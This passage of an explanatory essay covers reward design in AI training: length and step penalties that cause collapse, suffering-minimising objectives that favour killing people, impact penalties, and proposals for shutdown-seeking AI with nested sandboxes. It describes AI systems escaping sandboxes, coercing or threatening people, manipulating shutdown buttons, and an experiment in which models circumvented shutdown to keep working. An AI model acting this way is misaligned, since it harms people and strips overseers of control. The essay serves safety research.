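A model can also answer too soon. Long reasoning and repeated searches cost money, so designers often penalize them, much as a step penalty lowers an agent's reward for each move in a maze. If the penalty applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, a short failure scores better than a long one.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with several such penalties. Under the simplest, the model got 1 point for a right answer and lost up to 0.3 points in proportion to the length of its response in tokens (words or pieces of words).

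| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Charge on every answer, after 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Charge on every answer, after 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short right answers, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short right answers, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus for short right answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The model penalized on every answer first became more concise and then lost much of its ability. With a length limit of 8,192 tokens, its results correspond to a reward of about 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 after 1,200, so the very short answers scored worse even on the reward used in training.

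Lee and colleagues trace this collapse to groups in which every attempt is wrong. The scores in such a group differ only by length, so training favours the shortest attempt. Dividing by the spread of scores makes even a tiny length penalty matter, just as it does with a small reward for refusing. They tested eight methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers, and all eight collapsed.

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes this pressure, but one of the two runs still collapsed because the correct answers became too short. The adaptive version compares length with a running average for recent correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. It kept nearly all the model's accuracy with 62% fewer tokens. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar safeguards, such as switching off the penalty when accuracy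 drops.

A penalty on successful runs also needs a limit. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a right answer scores 1 − γ × length and a wrong one scores 0. With γ = 0.0001, a right answer longer than 10,000 tokens scores below zero, so giving up would score higher. *Bench2Robust* (2026) avoids this problem for agents that use software tools. A completed task scores 1 point, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, but never less than 0.3. An unfinished task scores at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Unless an agent incurs the separate penalty for repeating itself, it can't raise its score by abandoning a task it could finish.

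Rewarding efficiency alone gives an agent a reason to stop after its first success. *ASTRA* (2026) tested a reward equal to the number of subtasks solved divided by the number of tool calls. Solving one subtask out of five with one call earns 1, while solving all five with eight calls earns 0.63. The agent's conversations became much shorter, and training later collapsed. When the reward covered only completion, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. *ASTRA* instead uses the harmonic mean of the efficiency ratio and the share of subtasks solved, which gives the one-call run 0.33 and the complete run 0.77.

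Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward added points for correctness and for using the retrieved text, and subtracted them for tool calls and repeated searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. By then the agent searched only about once per question. Verma fixed this by multiplying all the terms except correctness by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises as the answer improves, so the agent loses no reward for searching thoroughly when its answer is completely wrong. Removing the other terms altogether made the agent flood the search tool with calls.

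Other designs avoid penalising the tool calls a task needs. On a task that requires four calls, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only those after the sixth. *SAAS* (2026) penalises searches when the model could have answered from memory, or when it searches more than it did in its shortest successful attempt. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

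Agents also stop early for reasons other than a charge. In a shopping test in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 of its hardest runs, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. It bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best available. *CAVEAT* attributes this to poor judgment about when a search is complete.

### Telling an empty solution from training collapse

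Sometimes a model almost stops producing output even though it gets no reward for doing so. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks that involved fixing real bugs in whole software projects. The model received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length. Within about 30 training steps, its outputs shrank to roughly four tokens.

Almost every attempt had failed, so most groups of attempts had identical scores and gave the model nothing to learn from. Verma blames the combination of rare successes, an all-or-nothing reward and a training method that didn't stop the model's choices from becoming too narrow. The four-token outputs couldn't fix a bug or pass the tests, so they didn't satisfy the objective.

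Verma changed the training method and added partial rewards over five more versions. The last version stayed stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The partial rewards had gone more to activity, such as running commands and editing files, than to repairs. Preventing the collapse did not make the task learnable, and Verma recommends easier tasks or training on guidance from a stronger model.

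A designer can check whether an objective can be met without doing the task by scoring a policy that does no work, such as one that always refuses or stops immediately, and comparing its score with the score for honest work.

| Task and reward | Empty policy | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at k = 3, with a 60% chance on each | 0 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia search with 0.05 for refusing | 0.05 | about 0.49 |
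| Mathematics with a length charge on every answer | 0 | about 0.75 |
| Bug fixing with a pass-or-fail reward | 0 | slightly above 0 |

Not answering scores higher than answering only in the first row, so that is the only case where the designer has to change the objective or get a more accurate model. In the other rows, not answering is a failure of training, and the designer can start from a more capable model, choose easier tasks, or change how the training method compares attempts.

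Not answering has to be compared with the best the model could do, as well as with what it does now. Che and colleagues' model scored below zero when it answered every question, so answering none looked like an improvement. Answering only the questions it knew the answers to would have scored higher than either.

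## Reducing suffering by removing those who suffer

Killing everyone would end human suffering. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued over whether this refutes the idea that morality is only about reducing suffering. The same problem arises when a designer gives an AI a goal about people. As Armstrong and Levinstein point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a powerful AI could meet the goal of curing a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body.

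### Popper's proposal and Smart's reply

Traditional utilitarianism judges an act by the well-being it produces, giving happiness and suffering equal and opposite weight. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected this symmetry in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is already doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. He proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness, a view now known as negative utilitarianism.

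Popper's reasons were partly political. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that rulers who pursue perfect happiness tend to impose their own values on others and to excuse misery now for happiness later. People can also agree more easily on what counts as misery than on what counts as happiness. Popper wanted governments to reform one institution at a time and to target problems such as poverty, unemployment and disease.

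In a short reply, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. His argument runs as follows:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If people live out their natural lives, there will be some suffering before they die.
3. If the ruler uses the weapon, nobody suffers during the attack or after it.
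4. The ruler therefore has a duty to use the weapon.

Smart considered the conclusion wicked and rejected the first premise. The second premise is hard to deny, since a single toothache in an otherwise happy world would be enough to make it true. In this calculation, each further year of human life can only add to the total suffering, just as each further step can only lower the total reward of the idealised agent whose rewards are all negative.

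The argument applies to the strong form of the view, which gives happiness no weight. Under a weaker form that gives happiness some weight, using the weapon is justified only if future suffering would outweigh future happiness.

### Testing the replies

Popper's defenders can answer that he was writing about public policy. A minister with a fixed budget can put relieving suffering before promoting happiness without facing a choice about ending humanity. In a paper also called *Negative utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), accepted this priority as a rule of thumb for policy, but not as an ultimate moral principle. This reply keeps Popper's practical advice but gives up the claim that only suffering matters. It also relies on a person who can tell when the rule of thumb no longer applies, so it offers little help to a designer who makes the rule a program's whole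 objective.

Another reply is to add other principles to negative utilitarianism. Popper had two, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and R. N. Smart conceded that his example did not quite work against Popper for this reason. But Smart thought these principles mattered mainly because tyranny causes misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the weapon is used. He argued that if they are independent principles, anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously should let it override them.

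That last step is weak, because Popper could rank the other principles higher. In 1996, Clark Wolf similarly proposed adding that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people live or die. Such a right blocks the weapon, but it may leave other ways to empty the world. If everyone freely chose to have no children, suffering would also end without anyone violating a right not to be killed.

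*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead changes the theory to measure the frustration of needs rather than suffering. If people need to go on living, killing them frustrates that need. But this rules out the weapon only if the frustrated need still counts after the person dies and outweighs all the unmet needs in the lives that would have followed.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) also lists practical reasons why killing everyone might fail to reduce suffering. Sentient life could evolve again. If only humans died, more wild animals might suffer in their place, with nobody left to help them. People who want to reduce suffering also have good reason to cooperate with those who hold other values. These reasons matter for anyone deciding how to act, but they depend on uncertain facts, and if the facts were different, the killing would still be right according to the theory.

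A related defence is that a moral person should become the kind of person who would never consider such an act. Knutsson objects that the act would still be right by the theory's standard, even if such a person would refuse to do it.

### The rival theory has a similar problem

Knutsson mainly argues that traditional utilitarianism is no safer, because it too can imply that killing everyone is right if happier beings replace them. The table gives an invented example with three options.

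| What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Everyone is killed and replaced | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Everyone is killed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second option is best under traditional utilitarianism, and the third is best under negative utilitarianism. If the third is unavailable, negative utilitarianism implies that everyone should be left alive, because the replacements would suffer more in total.

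A traditional utilitarian might say that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that "fewer" is unclear unless we specify how to count possible situations. The same problem affects the theorems about how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He also considers killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happier beings. Many readers will reject both kinds of killing, and they can do so consistently if they value something besides total well-being.

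If Knutsson is right, the ruler's weapon gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, but it may still be a good reason to reject both. So adding happiness to an AI agent's objective does not make the objective safe. The agent would no longer have a reason to leave the world empty if it expected more happiness than suffering, but it would gain a reason to replace the people in it.

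### Three people in pain

In 1963, H. B. Acton objected to the weapon argument, arguing that eliminating suffering is different from reducing it. J. J. C. Smart answered that this was like saying zero is not a number. Whether Smart was right depends on how one measures suffering.

Suppose three people have pain levels of 2, 4 and 6. An agent can remove them one by one, starting with the person in the most pain, or give all three a treatment that halves their pain.

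| Who remains | Total pain | Average pain | People in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, untreated | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| The people at 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The person at 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| All three, treated | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Total pain falls each time a person is removed, whatever the order. Treating everyone scores the same as removing the person in the most pain, and worse than removing two people. The number of people in pain is an even worse measure, because the treatment doesn't change it.

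The average depends on whom the agent removes. If it first removes the person whose pain is 2, the average rises from 4 to 5, and if it then removes the person at 4, the average rises to 6. An agent that minimises the average therefore has a reason to remove only people whose pain is above the average. Removing the two worst-off people lowers the average to 2, as does treating all three.

When the last person is gone, the average suffering is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the designer has to choose a value, perhaps without noticing. If the program records the average for an empty world as 0, that world gets the best possible score. If it records the worst possible level, say 10, the agent does better to keep one person. Neither value protects the first two people, since removing them still lowers the average.

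The choice can also depend on how a programmer words a check. In standard floating-point arithmetic, zero divided by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and testing whether this value is larger or smaller than any number always returns false. A check that accepts a result if the average is below 1 will therefore reject the empty world, while one that rejects a result if the average is 1 or more will accept it.

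### Fixing the population

The most direct solution is to keep scoring the same three people, whatever happens to them. If a removed person counts as a 10, removing the person at 6 raises the total from 12 to 16. The designer can also make survival a constraint, so that the agent may choose only among plans that keep all three alive, however much pain another plan would prevent.

The constraint has to name the people, because an agent that only has to keep the number at three could replace them with three others in less pain, as in Knutsson's example. Even with the people named, the agent could defeat the objective's purpose by keeping all three permanently unconscious, which brings their pain to zero without killing anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein describe how the list of prohibitions grows from killing to imprisonment to the loss of happiness or freedom, and has to keep growing as the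 AI becomes more powerful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also doubt that designers can specify all the relevant constraints.

### Comparing the outcome with doing nothing

A designer who can't list every forbidden act can penalise the agent for changing the world too much. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves something while doing as little else as possible. To measure how much the agent changes, the designer needs a baseline. Turner and colleagues compare three:

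- **The starting state.** The agent pays for any difference from how things were when it began, including changes it didn't cause. In one test, an agent stopped a moving pallet from reaching a person who was waiting for it.
- **The world if the agent had never acted.** The agent no longer pays for changes that would have happened anyway, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
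- **The world if the agent does nothing from now on.** The agent compares each action with inaction at that moment. Once it has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no reason to break it.

The difference would be important in medicine. Under the second baseline, the survival of a patient the agent had saved would count as a lasting deviation, which the agent could correct by letting the patient die.

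Turner and colleagues use the third baseline in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates Q, the return it could still get if it took a certain action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It then pays for any change in these values compared with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

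reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An irreversible act such as removing a person changes how well the agent could achieve many goals, so the penalty is large even if none of those goals involves people.

In a test on a small grid, a person paced across the agent's route and disappeared if the agent bumped into them. An ordinary learning agent went straight to its target and hit the person. An agent with the penalty avoided the person, even though its extra goals were random. The best version of the method passed all five tests. It compared simulated futures several steps ahead, because comparing only the next step can miss delayed harm.

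The method measures the agent's options rather than the person's welfare, so it protects the person only indirectly. It would give little protection to someone whose removal barely affected those options.

### How a strong penalty leads to doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of a low-impact AI as:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, μ is the weight of the penalty, and R is the AI's impact, measured against a world in which the AI was never switched on. One proposal is to compare the probabilities of a huge number of unrelated facts in the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that destroyed humanity would change a great many of these probabilities.

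In the example of the three people, let u be the reduction in total pain. Suppose the treatment has an impact of 1 and removing everyone has an impact of 20.

| What the AI does | μ = 0.2 | μ = 1 | μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats all three | 5.8 | 5 | −2 |
| Removes all three | 8 | −8 | −148 |

The AI scores highest by removing everyone if the penalty weight μ is below about 0.32, by treating them if μ is between about 0.32 and 6, and by doing nothing and leaving all three in pain if μ is higher.

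There may be no such range. Suppose the treatment requires a large medical programme with an impact of 12. If the designer starts with a high μ and slowly lowers it, the AI does nothing until μ drops below 0.6, and then removes everyone. The treatment never scores highest, because it reduces pain by only 0.5 points per unit of impact, compared with 0.6 for removal. In this example, a safe setting exists only if the treatment reduces pain by more per unit of impact than removal does. If impact were measured using stock prices and air pressure, three deaths might barely change the measure, so the penalty for removal would be small.

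Turner and colleagues observed the empty solution in their experiments. Reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could make no progress on any extra goal. The penalty therefore equalled the whole scale, which left a reward of 1 − λ for finishing the task, or 0.33 at their usual setting of λ = 0.67. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative, while doing nothing incurred no penalty, so the agent never finished.

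They suggest that a designer could lower λ until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the same procedure for a much more powerful AI and conclude that it doesn't seem especially safe. A designer might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next step might skip the safe range. They also suspect that some tasks have no safe range, because people would notice and discuss anything the AI did, and that attention could have large effects. The grid experiments support gradual tuning where a harmless route to the goal exists and a mistake only breaks a simulated vase, but they give little reason to rely on it when the first mistake could be irreversible.

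Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead to exempt the effect the designer wants from the penalty. An AI that gives advice, for example, could be penalized for any influence on the world except through the content of its message. This gives the AI less reason to stay silent, but it doesn't make the message safe. If the AI advises killing the three people to end their pain, someone still has to read the advice and refuse to follow it.

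## Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

A few researchers have proposed giving an AI the goal of ending its own run, whereas an impact penalty tries to restrain an AI that is pursuing some goal in the world. An AI that aims to be off has no reason to stop people from switching it off, but an AI with almost any other goal does, because it can't finish its work once it is off. As a safety measure, the designers would be deliberately building in the same failure that makes a simulated robot fall over on purpose.

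Martin and colleagues suggested this at the end of the paper in which they proved that an ideal agent with negative rewards seeks death. They were looking for a better tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI when it crosses some line. Designers usually have to specify the line, and a sufficiently intelligent AI may find a way around it. A death-seeking agent doesn't need one. It keeps running while it is too weak to destroy itself, and once it is competent enough, it ends itself instead of making itself ever more intelligent.

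Martin and colleagues called their proposal tentative because an agent looking for a way to destroy itself may choose one that also harms people. The designers would have to provide a safer way, which the researchers consider a significant challenge. The proposal also doesn't explain how to get useful work out of such an agent before it ends itself.

### Shutdown as payment for work

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the sole final goal of shutting down. People would keep the off switch out of its reach and offer access in exchange for work, so the AI would work in order to be shut down. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because the AI doesn't share people's goals but has to do something useful to reach its own.

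The AI also needs an "unfriendly environment", which prevents it from shutting itself down until it develops a dangerous ability. If the designers are worried that the AI will learn to hack, they can put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI then has to earn access to the button by working. If it learns to hack, it can open the safe and switch itself off instead, so it has no reason to hack anything else. If the worry is internet access, the designers can put the shutdown instructions on a website.

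Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages. One is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could count the AI as off when its use of computing power falls below some threshold, and could reward it in training for pressing a shutdown button. The same goal would work for an AI that manages a business and one that writes code.

A shutdown goal also gives the AI less reason to go to extremes. An AI told to make at least 1,000 paperclips may never be completely certain that it has made enough, so it keeps making and counting them, using more and more resources. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI that is still thinking can be sure it has not shut down yet.

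An AI with the goal of being shut down could still take extreme actions beforehand. If it expects only one chance to shut down, it might first disable anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might notice and stop it, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. People who notice could also let it shut down.

The third advantage is that the goal acts as a tripwire. An AI that acquires a dangerous ability should switch itself off, alerting the designers to the ability, so they don't have to monitor the AI constantly.

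### When the task is the easiest way out

Whether such an AI does any work depends on how much effort each route to shutdown takes. Let t be the effort of doing the task, q the effort of quitting directly, for example by breaking into the safe, and m the effort of coercing people into switching it off. If all three routes are certain to work, the AI takes the easiest one, so it does the task only when t is the smallest. The designers also want q to be smaller than m, so that an AI that finds the task too hard will quit without involving anyone:

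t < q < m

*A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, an August 2026 essay by Slime Mold Time Mold, makes this point half in jest. It compares the AI to the Meeseeks in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, creatures that find existence painful and vanish once they complete the task they were created for. If the task is too hard, they may decide it would be easier to kill the person who set it. An earlier post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, used the same comparison.

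The table gives invented efforts in hours for four versions of an AI.

| Version | Task (t) | Quitting (q) | Coercion (m) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 40 | 100 | the task |
| Twice as fast at everything | 5 | 20 | 50 | the task |
| Twice as fast, and expert at breaking locks | 5 | 2 | 50 | quits |
| Twice as fast, and expert at manipulating people | 5 | 20 | 2 | coerces people |

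The tripwire works as intended in the third version but fails in the fourth, because the outcome depends on which ability improves first. The second version shows another weakness. It can break into the safe in half the original time, but it still does the task because doing so takes only five hours. Rewarding the AI for its work can therefore hide a dangerous ability, since the AI doesn't need to use it.

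The designers can change q by choosing a different lock, but this doesn't let them get arbitrarily hard work out of the AI. Suppose the original version gets a task that takes 120 hours. With the existing lock, it quits, which takes 40 hours. With a lock that takes 150 hours to break, it coerces people, which takes 100 hours. No lock makes it do the task, because coercion is easier.

According to Slime Mold Time Mold, the task only has to be marginally easier than quitting. A small margin is risky, though, because the AI acts on its own estimates and may not trust people to switch it off as promised. Suppose each task takes t hours, and after each one people switch the AI off with probability p or otherwise give it another. It then expects to spend t/p hours on tasks. In the original version, a task takes 10 hours and quitting takes 40, so quitting is faster if p is below a quarter. Owners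 who keep asking for one more task therefore give the AI a reason to look for another way to get shut down.

The public list of specification gaming examples, including its misleading entry on Road Runner, inspired the essay, but the essay's comparison of efforts doesn't depend on that entry.

### An AI that makes people switch it off

A shutdown-seeking AI may need very little effort to coerce people into switching it off, because they already want to switch off a machine that behaves dangerously. People can respond to an AI that threatens them for money by switching it off, but the same response gives a shutdown-seeking AI what it wants.

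Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the AI might try to annoy or scare people into shutting it down. In their example, designers want cute pictures of animals, but the AI produces disturbing ones until they switch it off. They see this as a sign of a badly designed environment, which the designers can improve for the next version.

One suggested improvement is a slow shutdown. When the AI misbehaves, people reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or hasten its end. In the fourth row of the table, a 30-hour wait would raise the cost of coercion from 2 to 32, so the AI would go back to doing the task.

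This could work for disturbing pictures, which do little damage while the designers learn from them. It is less convincing if the AI has already released a program that will damage a power grid unless people switch the AI off by noon. Slowing the AI down doesn't stop the program, and people may give in. An AI that can predict this has a reason to choose such threats, and just one could be too harmful to treat as a lesson for the next version.

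In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give a general reason to doubt such penalties. An AI that gains from manipulating people will look for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They would prefer a design in which the AI has no incentive to look for them.

They therefore studied an AI that should shut down when its programmers press a button, but should have no reason to cause or prevent the press. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 10 points and shutting down after a press is worth c points. The programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The AI can give up 1 point of work to block the button, or to do something alarming that makes them certain to press it. Its expected scores are:

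- carrying on as normal: 5 + 0.5c
- blocking the button: 9
- provoking a press: c

The lost point doesn't appear in the last line because only c counts after a press. The AI blocks the button if c is below 8 and provokes a press if c is above 10. Between these values, it does neither. If blocking loses the AI only 0.1 points, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, setting c too low or too high creates these incentives, and note that c has to be more exact as manipulation loses the AI fewer points. A shutdown-seeking AI corresponds to a very high c, so by design it has the dangerous incentive to provoke a press.

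An alternative is to keep adjusting c so that the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this too can make the AI cause its own shutdown. In their example, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches the coin. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the AI expects a higher score if it builds the arm.

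Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach is easier to train because it needs only one goal, with no exact balance between two. They may be right, but their AI always has an incentive to cause a shutdown, whereas the indifferent AI has one mainly when it expects bad news.

### An exit that opens with dangerous abilities

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to ensure that an AI can always quit before it becomes able to coerce anyone. The AI's first goal is to shut itself down, and its second is to do useful work, which it pursues only if it fails at the first. Conitzer also considers promising shutdown as a reward for work. With the two ranked goals, however, the AI has a reason to shut itself down as soon as it can, even if the work is easy.

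The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach.

- The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so any ability that would worry the designers is enough to get out of it.
- Just outside it is a simple, fast and reliable off button.
- The outer sandbox is as hard and slow to break out of as possible.
- A restricted channel, such as text messages, lets the AI do useful work for people.

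The AI needs a separate way to shut down for each dangerous ability. If the designers fear unrestricted internet access, they can tell the AI about a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gets onto the internet, or persuades a person to visit the site, can then shut down at once. For manipulation, the designers can set puzzles about what people believe and want. Solving these has to be easier than manipulating a real person. In the fourth row of the table, such puzzles would lower q along with m, so the AI would quit.

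The wording of the goal also matters. If the AI's only goal is to press the button, it might find a way to do so without switching off, and then press it again and again to be sure. If its only goal is to be off, it might blow up the world to achieve this. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button. The AI should also do this quickly and change as little else as possible, which impact penalties might help with.

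### The four assumptions

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the valve to work. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each of its abilities, and counts one AI as weaker than another only if it has a lower score on every ability. For any dangerous AI, he assumes that there is some weaker set of scores for which four things hold:

- **(a)** Any AI with at least those scores can get out of the inner sandbox.
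- **(b)** Before building the dangerous AI, developers will try one with scores between the two sets, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- **(c)** That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- **(d)** The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody will ever build the dangerous AI. Anyone trying to build it would first try the intermediate one, which would be able to get out and would press the shutdown button, and the developers would stop there.

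For example, suppose the abilities are hacking and persuasion, each scored from 0 to 10. An AI is dangerous if it scores 8 or more on either, and it can shut itself down if it scores 5 or more on either. The developers build an AI that scores 3 on both, then one that scores 6 on hacking and 4 on persuasion. The second one shuts itself down, so they never build the next one they had planned, which would have scored 9 on hacking and 7 on persuasion.

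Assumption (a) fails if the designers overlook a dangerous ability. If they provide no exit for persuasion, an AI that scores 4 on hacking and 9 on persuasion will stay in the inner sandbox, where it can manipulate people through its text channel. Another ability might happen to open an exit first, but the designers can't count on that.

Assumption (b) fails if abilities improve in large jumps. Developers whose AIs go straight from scores of 4 and 4 to 9 and 7 get no warning. The new AI may still press the button, but by then the developers have already built a dangerous AI and are relying on it to do so.

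Assumption (c) can fail because an AI may not pursue the goal as written. A language model that has also learned to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown to complete those objectives first, perhaps making major changes in the world as it does so. Training may also produce an AI that seems to have the right goal only while people are evaluating it. Goldstein and Robinson admit that their proposal doesn't solve this problem either, and that an AI might lose the goal of shutting down if it can change its own desires.

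More speculatively, Conitzer adds that an AI might conclude that other AIs in the same position reason as it does. Under some theories of rational choice, it should then help them shut down before it presses its own button, because its decision to help is evidence that they would help it too. Conitzer suggests telling the AI to shut itself down without help from other AIs, which might remove this incentive.

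Assumption (d) depends on what people do after a shutdown. A company could restart the AI and make the exit harder to reach. This might be sensible if the company has studied what happened and found the ability harmless. But if it strengthens the inner sandbox every time without investigating, it will eventually be containing an AI that can do damage. Competition between companies makes this more likely.

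Conitzer doesn't expect all four assumptions to hold, and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. He also asks whether one could prove the weaker claim that adding the valve to other safety measures never makes an AI less safe. One reason to doubt this is that the shutdown goal gives an AI a new motive for coercion. If the exits don't open in time, it may threaten people to get itself switched off.

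### Wasted effort and dependence

An AI whose top priority is being shut down may spend all its time looking for a way to make that happen. If it ranks any chance of shutdown above any amount of useful work, it should never stop searching, because the chance of finding a way never quite reaches zero. Conitzer thinks designers can avoid this by setting things up so that the AI is soon better off giving up the search and working.

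This requires an AI that can weigh the two goals against each other. Suppose it values an hour of work at 2 points and a shutdown at 100 points. It starts 50% sure that it can solve the puzzle that opens the exit, and if it can, each hour of trying has a 50% chance of success. After five failed hours, its confidence that it can solve the puzzle has fallen to 1 in 33, and the next hour has only about a 1.5% chance of success. Another hour of trying is then worth about 1.5 points, less than an hour of work, so the AI switches to work. A company might still leave out the valve to save those five hours.

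A different problem arises if the AI runs for a long time before it manages to shut itself down. By then, people may depend on it, perhaps even for their survival. They could go back to an older, less capable version if the shutdown doesn't cause too much damage right away. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, made the shutdown possible, the older version may be able to shut itself down too.

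Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves. These would also reduce wasted effort, because a short failed attempt would be strong evidence that the AI can't solve the puzzle. The website fits this description less well, because an AI might gain internet access years after its release through someone else's mistake.

### Teaching the goal

Designers also have to get the AI to learn the right goal. Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding the AI in training each time it presses a shutdown button, but they acknowledge that it could learn a different goal. It might come to value pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that pressing it doesn't cause a shutdown. Or it might try to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to make sure someone always restarts it.

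The AI also needs a safe idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that regards all its copies as part of itself and tries to destroy the world so that none of them ever runs again. But if the goal covers only a single running copy, the others can carry on after it stops. This matters in practice for language models, which often run as many copies at once.

A goal of temporary shutdown has its own dangers. Slime Mold Time Mold considers an AI that loses points for every second it is active (a step penalty) but can put itself to sleep. Such an AI might first kill everyone so that nobody could wake it. Slime Mold Time Mold argues that an AI that wants to die wouldn't need to do this, but that holds only if the AI doesn't care whether someone later restarts it from a stored copy.

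A shutdown-seeking AI might also build other AIs to help with its task. Soares and colleagues found that their indifferent AI would not give up anything, however small, to make such helpers obey the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to be more careful, because a helper with the wrong goal could cause trouble for it too. But it has this reason to be careful only until it shuts down.

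Rewarding progress towards shutdown creates another difficulty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such an agent may stay on to collect the rewards. Suppose it gets 50 points for shutting down and 1 point for every step it spends with its hand on the switch. With a discount rate γ of 0.99, shutting down at once returns 50, while standing at the switch forever returns 100. At this discount rate, waiting is better if the reward per step exceeds 1% of the reward for shutting down.

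Designers can accidentally create this problem when they learn a reward from people's choices. People tend to prefer recordings in which the agent seems to be on its way to success, and the learning algorithm may treat being on the way as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues point to agents trained with a learned reward on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agents stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The shutdown thought experiment has the same structure, because the agent can repeat the step before the goal any number of times but can reach the goal only once.

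Goldstein and Robinson's reward avoids this problem if it is zero until the agent presses the button, though the agent may then learn slowly. Designers who want to reward progress can use potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Whether the cure is needed

These risks may be worth taking if ordinary AIs are likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the evidence for this is weaker than many researchers assume. He asks specifically whether it is hard to build a competent AI that would obey a request to stop if its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

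In the most thorough experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

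Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and the models stopped resisting entirely. This suggests that they had been trying to finish their assigned task and were unsure which instruction took priority. Thorstad also points out that the experiment involved a single task with no significant harm at stake.

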